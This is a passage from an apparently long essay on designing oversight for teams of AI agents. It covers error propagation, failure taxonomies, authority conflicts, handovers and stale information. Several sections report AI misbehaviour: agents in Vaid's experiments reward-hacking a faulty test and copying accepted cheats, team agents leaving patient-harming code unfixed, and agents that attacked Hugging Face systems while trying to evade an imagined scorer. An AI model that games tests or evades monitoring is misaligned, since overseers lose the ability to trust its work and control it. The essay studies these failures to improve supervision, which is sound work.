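The ratios in the third column come from dividing the average failure rates. Kim and colleagues give their own range of about 1.1 to 1.3. Once they controlled for other features of coordination, the extra-work measure didn't significantly predict performance (p = 0.66). They also used a single value of this measure for each design across all tasks, which makes it hard to separate the spread of errors from other differences between the designs.

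Their breakdown of errors is more useful for designing supervision. "Context omission", where an agent fails to use information established earlier, is the closest category to loss in retelling. It occurred at rates of 24.1 percent in independent teams, 11.2 percent in decentralised teams and 8.3 percent in centralised ones. Independent teams had no coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, because their agents didn't communicate. The rate of these failures was 1.8 percent in centralised teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication. A checking layer therefore seems to catch lost information, but each extra channel gives agents another chance to misunderstand one another.

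*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) criticises the study for not separating the size of a task from the design of the team. It also notes that agents in a tree usually do different subtasks, so adding branches doesn't give any subtask a second check. If ten agents each complete their own part correctly 95 percent of the time, and the result needs all ten parts, the team succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Although these agents work side by side, their success rate is the same as that of a ten-layer chain in which each layer is correct 95 percent of the time.

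Kim and colleagues used models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their absolute failure rates are out of date. More capable models did better in every design, but they don't necessarily correct one another more. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models agreed almost completely and corrected few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that better models write more persuasive explanations, so other agents are more likely to defer to them.

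*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to errors in their input, then combines these responses to predict how far an error will spread through a team. Experiments across several models and workflows support the method's predictions of how strongly errors spread in one case relative to another. The method may help a designer choose between two layouts before building them, but it doesn't show how often either will fail.

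### How teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. In the latest version, which covers 1,642 recorded runs, the groups make up these shares:

- **System design**, such as agents that disobey the task specification or lose the conversation history: 44.2 percent
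- **Misalignment between agents**, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input: 32.4 percent
- **Checking the result**, such as accepting an output without adequate verification: 23.5 percent

An earlier version gave 42, 37 and 21 percent, and other writers still quote those figures. Both sets of figures are shares of observed failures, not the probability that a team will fail. About a third of the failures involve one agent's beliefs about another, but improving messages between agents would not prevent most of the failures in the other two groups.

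Case studies in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) show two of these groups in teams of agents that estimate the probability of events. In a sequential pipeline, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. In another team, agents did check one another's answers by criticising them, but pressure to agree suppressed a minority view that was correct.

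MAST may not cover every supervision structure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of MAST's 14 failure types, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Other failures get worse, such as a lead agent not asking for the information it needs. Some are new, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a useful ability. The shop's lead and monitor keep separate records, so they are closer to a system whose agents keep their own contexts.

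*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) adds a taxonomy of communication failures in multi-round discussions. It covers only discussions that ended with a wrong answer, so a designer can't tell from it which failures usually lead to a wrong answer and which ones teams usually overcome.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

The most detailed experiments on how bad behaviour spreads between agents concern reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how someone grades the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents.

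Each agent received a programming problem with several visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned that wrong answer.

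Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, called the record, that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent cheated.

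A further experiment traced this increase to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 lone agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

Once an accepted cheat was in the record, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

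| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So shared records produce the effect only in some models. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

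The agents misread the feedback they used to update their process models. "Accepted" meant only that the code had passed the visible tests, but many agents treated it as approval of the method, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake when an indicator showed that a valve had been commanded to close and they took it as proof that the valve had closed. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent.

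A false belief about approval doesn't fully explain the cheating, because the record also showed agents how to cheat. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. This may be the most important result for someone designing supervision. Rejecting the cheats didn't stop the cheating from spreading, because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. Vaid didn't test whether removing it would help.

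Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was labelled "accepted". In a different set-up with unlabelled work, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. The warning's location also mattered, as a note in the record beside an honest agent's code made almost no difference, with 78 of 84 agents cheating instead of 81.

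Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Overall, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest did so 2 percent of the time. Some of this difference may have other causes, because Vaid didn't assign cheating neighbours at random beyond the planted one. In a separate experiment, for instance, seeing six honest teammates fail led 14 percent of agents to cheat.

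The habit carried over to new work only under some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a new conversation may therefore limit the spread, but it would also lose any useful knowledge the old one contained.

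Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results show that cheating can spread quickly once it is in a shared record, but not how often it enters one in ordinary work. The agents that copied the cheats were workers, and the experiments didn't test whether a supervisor becomes more lenient after seeing another supervisor approve a cheat.

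### Slow drift in a company's controls

Errors can also spread over months, through changes that each seem reasonable. Carlucci and colleagues looked for such changes in their generic AI company, using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). Analysts use STPA to identify unsafe commands, and FRAM to examine whether ordinary variation in people's and machines' work could combine to cause harm even if every control works as designed.

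The researchers divided the company's work into six functions. A developer gives tasks to a coding agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide what enters the codebase, and a monitoring team examines the agent's sessions afterwards. Another group provides the computing infrastructure, and another sets policies. The researchers traced how each function's output affects the others and found four ways that control could weaken.

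The first is correlated drift. The same policies set the coding standards, the agent's restrictions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. Over time, staff may grant more exceptions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the agent produces more code. Pressure to work faster, fatigue from false alarms and growing trust in the agent push all these decisions toward weaker oversight.

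Suppose a harmful change has to get past four independent controls, each of which misses 10 percent of such changes. Together they miss 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If each control drifts until it misses 30 percent, together they miss 0.3⁴, or 81 in 10,000. Someone looking at only one control would see its miss rate triple, but not the 81-fold increase for the whole system. Each supervisor's model of the others would also be out of date, because it would still be based on their earlier miss rates.

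The second pattern is the model swap discontinuity, where the agent has been replaced but the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Unlike slow drift, it happens too suddenly for anyone to notice a trend. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that this could happen when a company gives its own staff a new model before testing is finished.

In the third pattern, the agent's code gradually becomes the standard for judging its later code. The agent reads the codebase before each task, so it learns from every change that reviewers have accepted. It also writes tests and documentation. If it misunderstands how the shop should handle refunds, for example, the same mistake may appear in the code, the test and the manual. A reviewer who finds that all three agree doesn't have independent evidence that the code is right, because the same agent wrote all three.

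The fourth pattern concerns the explanation the agent attaches to its code. A reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code does what the agent intended but not whether the intention was right. More time wouldn't necessarily help, because the explanation can influence careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. But without it, reviewers would understand complicated changes more slowly and might miss other problems.

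Carlucci and colleagues derived all four patterns from public documents, and nobody has yet confirmed them in a working company. FRAM normally relies on watching how people do their jobs, but the researchers could study only how companies say the work should be done. They used a language model to suggest candidate patterns and discarded two, one because the company's existing controls made it unrealistic and the other because it was an ordinary software-quality problem. Their analysis also assumes that the agent isn't trying to evade its supervisors.

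A company with access to its own records could check for these patterns. To detect drift, the researchers suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the share of activity that is monitored, and the time from an alert to someone acting on it. To measure the influence of explanations, a company could run a small experiment in which some reviewers see the code with the agent's explanation and others see only the code, then compare how many deliberately inserted faults each group finds.

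## Deciding who has authority and handing it over

When the monitor paused the shop's worker and the lead resumed it, the worker followed the lead because the lead's command came last. Nobody in the example chose that rule; it followed from storing a single "paused or running" setting, which each new command overwrites. A designer who wants a different outcome has to decide beforehand whose command counts in a conflict, who must act when nobody else does, and how one controller passes its authority to another.

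### Rules for settling a conflict

Each case below involves the same conflict. Just before the deletion, the lead orders the worker to resume without knowing why the monitor paused it.

If the latest command wins, the worker deletes the records. The rule has some merit, since no controller can lock the others out and later commands often reflect newer information. Here, though, the lead's command was later but based on worse information. Controllers that notice they have been overruled may also keep repeating their commands, so that the worker stops and starts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should assign work to one another, describes a similar oscillation when agents keep passing a task back and forth, and suggests cooldown periods. A cooldown would end the stopping and starting, but if the last command before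 it was "resume", the worker would keep running.

With a fixed priority, the records survive only if the monitor outranks the lead. Aviation regulators ranked TCAS above air traffic control because its information is fresher. By the same reasoning, the monitor should have the final say on deletions. It shouldn't have the final say on everything, because it doesn't know how many orders the shop is losing. A fixed priority works badly when the senior controller is wrong or missing. For example, if the monitor crashes just after a routine pause, the lead can't restart the worker.

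If the most cautious command wins, a pause overrides a resume regardless of which arrives first, and the records survive. The software has to store each controller's pause separately and let the worker run only when no pauses remain. The lead can then lift its own old pause without cancelling the monitor's.

But this rule assumes that pausing is safe. It is safe to pause before the deletion, but a pause halfway through an operation could itself lose data. The shop also takes no orders while it waits. An airliner may have no cautious command to fall back on, since it can't stop and neither "climb" nor "descend" is safer in itself. The designer therefore has to build a safe fallback state into the system. In the shop, the worker could finish or reverse its current operation before pausing, and the shop could go back to taking orders on the old database.

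A majority vote needs a third voter, because the lead and the monitor would tie. Suppose the third voter is the platform team, which has also seen only the word "paused" and wants the shop open. The deletion then goes ahead by two votes to one, even though the only voter that has read the script voted against it.

Voting works better when every voter has examined the evidence. Suppose three supervisors each read every script, miss 10 percent of dangerous steps and wrongly object to 2 percent of harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the rules compare as follows:

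| Rule | Dangerous steps that go ahead | Harmless steps that the supervisors stop |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor decides alone | 10% | 2% |
| Any objection stops the worker | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| A majority must object | 2.8% | 0.12% |

In 100,000 steps, 100 of them dangerous, the cautious rule would prevent 2.7 more accidents than a majority vote and cause about 5,760 more needless stops. The cautious rule is the better choice if one accident does more harm than about 2,100 needless stops. If each stop loses the shop a minute of orders, 2,100 stops lose about 35 hours of trading, and permanently losing the customer records would surely be worse. Under either rule, supervisors that share blind spots would miss more dangerous steps than the table shows.

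The last option is to refer the conflict upward to the officer, who can hear both sides and so could make the best-informed decision, but this takes time. If the deletion is 40 seconds away and the officer needs ten minutes, the decision will come too late unless the worker waits. If it does wait, the shop is applying the cautious rule for those ten minutes and needs the same safe state. Thirty such conflicts a day would take five hours of the officer's time, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them out of habit.

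They propose letting the system reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible, but terminating immediately or having a human decide if the task is critical and irreversible. This is a sensible way to save the officer's time, although immediate termination again assumes that stopping is safe.

For the shop, a combination would probably work best. Any supervisor can pause the worker but must give a reason, and the worker finishes or reverses its current operation before pausing. Only that supervisor or the officer can lift the pause. If nobody has decided within ten minutes, the shop reopens on the old database. The company would have to prepare that fallback before the move begins, which is extra work even if nobody uses it.

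### When each controller leaves it to another

None of these rules helps with what Kopeikin calls a gap in authority, as when the lead and the monitor each expected the other to check the copied records. In a related tendency that social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, people are less likely to step in when others are present who could.

AI agents can behave similarly. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with business goals. In the two software tasks, the team had a project manager agent, which divided the job into eight modules, and eight coder agents, which wrote one module each and couldn't message one another. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically with about 30 runs for each model and team design.

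One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget allowed treatment for only 14, so a program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to choose between the goals, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

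Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. The table shows how many percentage points the single agent and four changes to the team gained over the plain team:

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety document | Team with lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
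| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| All five | 24.1 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 31.8 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file, including other coders' modules. The safety document was a specification for the whole system. The manager wrote it before dividing up the work and shared it with every coder. The safety lead and the safety document together were the most reliable. The group chat almost closed the gap for Mythos Preview but did not help Opus 4.6.

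Mutual criticism didn't reliably help either. Srinivasan and colleagues tried reviews by separate reviewers, by fellow coders and by the manager, each with ordinary instructions and with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. They also told every coder it was personally responsible for safety, and required coders to report any concern to the manager. Reporting to the manager is a form of referral upward, and it depends on a coder noticing a problem first.

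The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had run the complete program on real data, seen it harm patients and tried to fix it. On average, an agent discovered harm in only 27 percent of the plain teams' runs. Agents that did see a problem sometimes ignored it, argued that it didn't matter or said that another agent should deal with it. Keeping to an assigned module is usually good behaviour, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work can cause other problems, but here it left no agent responsible for the whole program.

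Testing, discovery and attempted fixes seem to explain most of the gap. Across all models, the single agent's advantage shrinks from 24.1 points to 3.9 once the analysis accounts for these behaviours. The gain from the safety lead shrinks similarly, from 26.4 points to 6.4. The gain from the safety document hardly changes, from 15.2 points to 14.4, so the document probably worked differently, by making each coder more cautious within its own module. This could be why the safety lead and the document work well together.

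The researchers assigned the team designs at random but could only observe the behaviours, so the analysis doesn't prove that missing tests and fixes caused the gap. The model that marked the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, which could have influenced its marks, although it had to quote evidence for each one. A high safety score doesn't necessarily mean a good program, because a program that treated everybody would catch every case, as 31 percent of the sepsis runs did. When Mythos Preview teams with a lead and a document beat the single agent by about 25 points, they may simply have been more willing to spend money.

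The second software task gave weaker support. Agents built a news recommender that picked 50 of 90 articles, aiming to attract many views while avoiding misinformation. Half the articles were misinformation, and these tended to be more popular. Single agents' lists scored 12.4 points better than the plain teams' on avoiding misinformation. The safety lead alone recovered 1.5 points of that gap, the document 5.3, and the two together 8.5. Testing, discovery and fixes explained 16 percent of the gap, a share that wasn't statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest here, at about 3 points, so a company can't predict from one task how a model's teams will behave on another.

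The third experiment gave teams of 11 or 12 agents ten consulting assignments, ranging from waste management at a car plant to evading sanctions. An AI judge scored the proposals for ethics from 1 to 7. Teams of Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Opus 4.7 showed some gaps between teams and single agents, and the other models showed smaller ones.

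All this evidence comes from Claude models. For the shop, it suggests making one controller responsible for confirming that the copy is complete, giving it the power to hold back the deletion, and writing the requirement where every agent can read it. Someone then has to keep that document up to date. Problems that the responsible controller misses also matter more, particularly if the others stop checking because they know it is responsible.

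### Handing over a process model

Any named controller will eventually need a successor, whether because an agent's context window fills up, a company replaces a model, or a safety officer goes home at night. The successor takes over the role immediately, but does not receive the predecessor's process model with it.

Suppose a new monitoring agent takes over while the shop's worker is paused. A proper handover would have five steps:

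1. **State:** The old monitor reports that it paused the worker because the next step deletes the old records, and that these are the only verified set.
2. **Pending actions:** It lists what is still under way, such as a report that the officer hasn't answered and a comparison of the two databases that will finish in half an hour.
3. **Known doubts:** It says what it doesn't know. This morning's orders may be missing from the copy, and an earlier script may still be running.
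4. **Repetition by the receiver:** The new monitor explains the situation in its own words, including what must happen before it would lift the pause.
5. **Explicit acceptance:** The new monitor confirms that it has taken over, and the lead and the officer receive the same message. It can also refuse, for example because it lacks access to the comparison.

The designer must also decide who has authority during the handover. If the old monitor gives up its authority when it sends the notes, and the notes get lost, nobody is in charge. If it keeps its authority until it receives the new monitor's acceptance, and the acceptance gets lost, both monitors are in charge. Another round of confirmation doesn't remove the problem, because that message could get lost too. Having two monitors in charge is safer than having none when the command is to pause the worker, but riskier when the command is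 to resume it. So during the handover, both monitors should be able to pause the worker and neither should be able to resume it, provided the paused state is safe.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital doctors hand over patients at the end of every shift, and researchers have studied how to do it well. I-PASS is a standard format for these handovers. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points. The format covers most of the five steps above but has no separate step for accepting responsibility.

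The best-known study, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals. It compared six months before the programme with six months after:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | 23% lower |
| Harm that doctors could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 | 30% lower |
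| Harm that they could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Handovers took about as long as before, 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4. Unpreventable harm stayed roughly the same, which is reassuring because better handovers shouldn't affect it. But there were no comparison hospitals without the programme, so other improvements during the same period may have contributed to the fall in errors. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, even though handovers improved at all of them. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, but the doctors who classified the errors did not. The programme also included workshops, role-play, feedback from senior doctors and a poster campaign, so it is unclear how much the format itself contributed.

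Many of the same researchers later extended the programme to 32 hospitals. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of handovers in which the receiver gave a very good or excellent repetition rose from 31 to 83 percent. Junior doctors reported 47 percent fewer cases of harm from bad handovers. That figure is less reliable than the 2014 one because it comes from surveys of doctors who knew about the programme, and the doctors returned only 59 percent of them. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, although statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data.

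A stricter test, in which six children's intensive care units in Argentina adopted I-PASS in a random order in 2018 and 2019, found no benefit to patients. Handovers became more complete, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 cases per 1,000 days in hospital. The confidence interval runs from a 26 percent reduction to a 34 percent increase, so a modest benefit is still possible. Some units had used the programme for only four months, and intensive care staff may already have been catching problems that a poor handover would cause elsewhere. Together, the hospital results are good evidence that a standard format gets more information across, but weaker evidence that this prevents harm.

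None of these studies involved AI agents, whose handovers may fail for different reasons. A tired doctor can forget to mention something, while an AI agent can pass on its whole transcript, but its successor may still overlook an important line. A short list of pending actions and doubts should help in both cases.

A doctor who can repeat the plan has probably understood it, but a language model can paraphrase it fluently and still act on a different assumption, so repetition is a weaker check for models. A better check would be to ask the new monitor what it would do in a specific case, such as when the lead requests a resume before the comparison has finished. The old monitor, or a program with the right answers, could then compare the reply with the plan. This test may still miss a mistake that both agents share because they run on the same model.

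An agent that inherits a complete transcript can also pick up bad habits from it. In Vaid's experiments, cheating carried over to the next problem far more often when an agent continued in the same conversation than when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Giving the successor notes with links to the original evidence may therefore be safer than giving it the full conversation.

### What to write down when delegating a task

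Delegation is a partial handover, because the controller passes on a task and some authority but remains responsible for the result. Tomašev and colleagues set five requirements for it:

- The delegating agent keeps assessing whether the other agent is able to do the work.
- It can change the plan or switch agents partway through.
- Others can audit both the process and the result.
- The method works for very large markets of agents.
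- One failure or security breach doesn't spread through the whole system.

The written specification must at least define roles, limits on resources, how often the agent reports progress, and the certificates it needs to prove its ability. An agent that delegates part of its task may pass on only the permissions that part requires. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human at the top for renewed authority. The proposal is a design without experiments, and much of it concerns markets where agents bid for work, which a company with four controllers doesn't need.

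Engineers have an older model for written instructions. NASA uses formal task cards for spacecraft maintenance, which leave technicians little room to interpret what they must do. A similar card for an AI agent that searches for new drugs could contain numerical targets, a ranking of goals and a list of excluded compounds. The two kinds of document cover different ground:

| Question | Task card for an AI agent | Delegation specification |
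|---|---|---|
| What counts as success? | Numerical targets, such as a maximum risk of toxicity | A result that someone can verify precisely |
| Which goal comes first? | A fixed ranking, with patient safety above speed | A balance of cost, speed, quality and privacy that the delegating agent chooses |
| What may the agent use? | A cap on computing time | Resource limits and the minimum permissions |
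| When does a human step in? | When the agent's confidence falls below 75 percent, for example | When a critical, irreversible task fails, or when authority needs renewing |
| Who is liable for work passed further down? | No entry | The agent that passed it on |

A fixed ranking would have helped in the sepsis task, where the agents had two incompatible goals and no instruction about which mattered more. The confidence threshold is less useful because AI models are often overconfident. In the shop, the lead was quite sure that the pause was routine, so the threshold wouldn't have alerted anyone.

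Neither document requires a description of the work's current state, so a designer should add the state, pending actions and known doubts from the handover procedure.

The most useful idea in the DeepMind proposal may be "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the result, and otherwise divides it further. For example, "Move the customer records" is hard to verify as a single task, but it can be divided into copying, comparing, switching over and deleting, each with a clear test. The worker can't start deleting until the comparison has succeeded. But tests of the parts don't cover everything. The sepsis teams also divided their work into modules, and the finished program could still miss patients without any agent noticing. The specification therefore needs to name someone who tests the complete system and has the authority to change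 any part of it.

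## Keeping the controllers' models up to date

A handover note or written specification can be accurate when a controller reads it and out of date an hour later. The worker moves to its next step, the platform team changes a permission, and new orders arrive in a database that someone already checked. Every controller therefore needs a way to learn about changes. A designer can have all the controllers read one shared record, have each level report to the level above, or have the controllers message one another directly.

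### Shared records, hierarchies and peer messages

| | One shared record | Reports up a hierarchy | Messages between peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Until the reader next looks: five minutes on average if it looks every ten | The waits at every level added together: 15 minutes on average for three levels that each report every ten | Seconds, if the sender knows who needs the news |
| A broken link | Cuts off one reader, but a failure of the record itself cuts off everyone | Hides everything below the break from everyone above it | Leaves one pair out of step |
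| Correcting a wrong entry | One new entry reaches everyone who looks again | The correction climbs the same levels, and each supervisor has to redo its summary | The sender has to find everyone who heard the error, including at second hand |

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares similar designs for teams of AI agents. In a hierarchy, the lead agent becomes a bottleneck. If a security agent finds a flaw that affects another agent's work, the lead has to recognise this and pass it on, and details often disappear after several such handoffs. The whole team also halts if the lead fails, whereas agents that share a data store can carry on when one of them stops. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the shared store, which can also fail.

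The post recommends locking, versioning and dividing up the data so that agents don't overwrite one another's work. None of these measures corrects a false entry, because an entry can be correctly versioned and still be false. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) describes how a false belief contributed. A few agents concluded from a research paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any solution that didn't use the intended security flaw. No such check existed, but the belief spread through the agents' message board, and their efforts to evade the imagined monitoring helped motivate the attack. None of the agents could see how the scorer worked, so reading more of the board would not have corrected them.

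Every entry in the shop's shared record should therefore give its author, time and supporting evidence. When someone corrects an entry, the software should alert every controller that read the old version, since a controller that has already acted on it has no reason to check it again. Auditors need to keep the old entry, but the agents may be better off without it, because agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied cheats that had been rejected.

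In a hierarchy, a supervisor that receives no reports can't tell whether nothing has happened or the link has broken, so each level should also send a regular "no change" message.

Direct messages work best among a few controllers because the number of pairs grows quickly, from six with four controllers to 120 with 16 and 499,500 with 1,000. More communication doesn't necessarily help. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a group chat did not reliably restore safe behaviour in their teams. A message bus reduces the number of links by having agents subscribe to the topics they need and a router deliver each message to the subscribers. But if the router drops a message, the system keeps running and nobody notices the loss.

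For the shop, the designer could combine the three. The shared record would hold short facts such as who has paused the worker, a direct message would announce each change, and questions that need judgement would go through the hierarchy.

### How often a model is out of date

The cost of infrequent updates is easy to estimate. Suppose the state changes at random at an average rate r, and a controller refreshes its model every T. If the last refresh was a time s ago, the chance that nothing has changed since is e^(−rs), so the chance that the model is stale is 1 − e^(−rs). A randomly chosen moment is equally likely to fall anywhere between two refreshes, so the average chance is

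(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−rs)) ds = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT)

When rT is small, this is close to rT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the chance of a stale model.

The formula treats each refresh as instant. If the information is already a time d old when it arrives, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−rd)(1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). Two controllers can also disagree because they refreshed at different moments. If their refresh times are unrelated, they hold different values whenever a change fell between their latest refreshes, which has an average chance of 1 − 2(rT − 1 + e^(−rT))/(rT)². For two changes an hour, the results are:

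| Refresh interval | Model out of date | Out of date if information arrives 30 minutes late | Two controllers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 37% | 77% | 26% |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 69% | 10% |
| 3 minutes | 5% | 65% | 3% |
| 36 seconds | 1% | 64% | 0.7% |

Frequent refreshing helps little when the information itself is late, as the third column shows for the 30-minute review delay at Carlucci and colleagues' generic AI company. Judging a system by whether its controllers agree is also risky, as the last column shows. Two controllers that refresh every 30 minutes at the same moment would never disagree, but both would still be wrong 37 percent of the time.

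These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Changes occur at a constant average rate and independently of one another.
- The refresh times have nothing to do with the changes.
- Every refresh is complete and correct.
- Any change makes the old model wrong, and the process never returns to an earlier state.

The last assumption fails for a worker that switches between paused and running, because a second change undoes the first. If the worker switches twice an hour on average, in either direction, a 30-minute refresh leaves the model wrong 28 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. But a controller that sees "paused" at two refreshes in a row may have missed that the worker resumed and was then paused again for a more serious reason.

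Changes also tend to cluster. If all 16 changes in an eight-hour day happen during the one-hour database move, the average is still two an hour. A controller that refreshes every 30 minutes would have a stale model for only about 11 percent of the day, but 88 percent of the hour that matters most. The designer should use the rate during the most dangerous operation rather than the daily average.

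Refreshing every 36 seconds means 100 updates an hour, of which about two report a change. The rest take up space in an AI agent's context window. Sending a message only when something changes avoids this, but if a message is lost, the controller will act as if nothing has changed. A sensible compromise is to send a message at every change and also have ordinary software compare the controller's values with the source every few minutes, alerting the agent only when they differ.

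### What messages cannot guarantee

Some disagreement would remain even with very fast messages. Computer scientists explain why with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general proposes an attack at dawn. The other sends back a confirmation but can't be sure that it arrived. Another confirmation could get lost too, as in the handover between the shop's two monitors.

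No number of confirmations can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some exchange of messages did. The general who sends the last message can't know whether the enemy captured the messenger, and so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message never arrives, so the plan would work without it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message in turn, until the generals attack without having communicated at all.

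The shop has a similar problem when it switches databases. Suppose the lead turns on orders in the new database and the platform team turns them off in the old one. Orders go into both databases if only the lead acts, and the shop takes no orders if only the platform team does.

In the 1980s, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed that the generals lack common knowledge of the plan, which they need to guarantee that they act simultaneously. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each confirmation adds only one more level. Halpern and Moses proved that no exchange over an unreliable channel can create common knowledge. The same is true if every message is certain to arrive but nobody knows exactly when.

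The proof rules out certainty, but good odds are still possible. If each message independently has a 10 percent chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all five copies is 1 in 100,000. The designer can often avoid the need for simultaneous action too. The platform team could turn off the old database first, and the lead could turn on the new one only after hearing that the old one is off. A lost confirmation would keep the shop shut until someone asked again, but the orders would never end up in two places.

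A shared record has the same limits if the company keeps copies of it in several places. In 2002, Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved Eric Brewer's conjecture that a system can't guarantee both consistency and availability when its network splits. Consistency, in their sense, means that every reader gets the latest value written, which is narrower than agreement with the real state of the process. Availability means that every working copy answers every request. Suppose the monitor writes "paused" in one copy, and the lead then reads the other copy, which the split has cut off. That copy must either return the old value, which breaks consistency, or give no answer, which breaks availability.

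With three copies, the side that can reach two of them may continue while the third copy refuses requests. Most controllers keep working, but any that can reach only the third copy have to wait.

The designer can make this choice separately for each command. As in a handover, either side should be able to record a pause during a split, but lifting a pause should require a copy known to be up to date. Even so, the monitor's pause can't reach a worker on the other side of the split.

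### Expiring permissions and other practical substitutes

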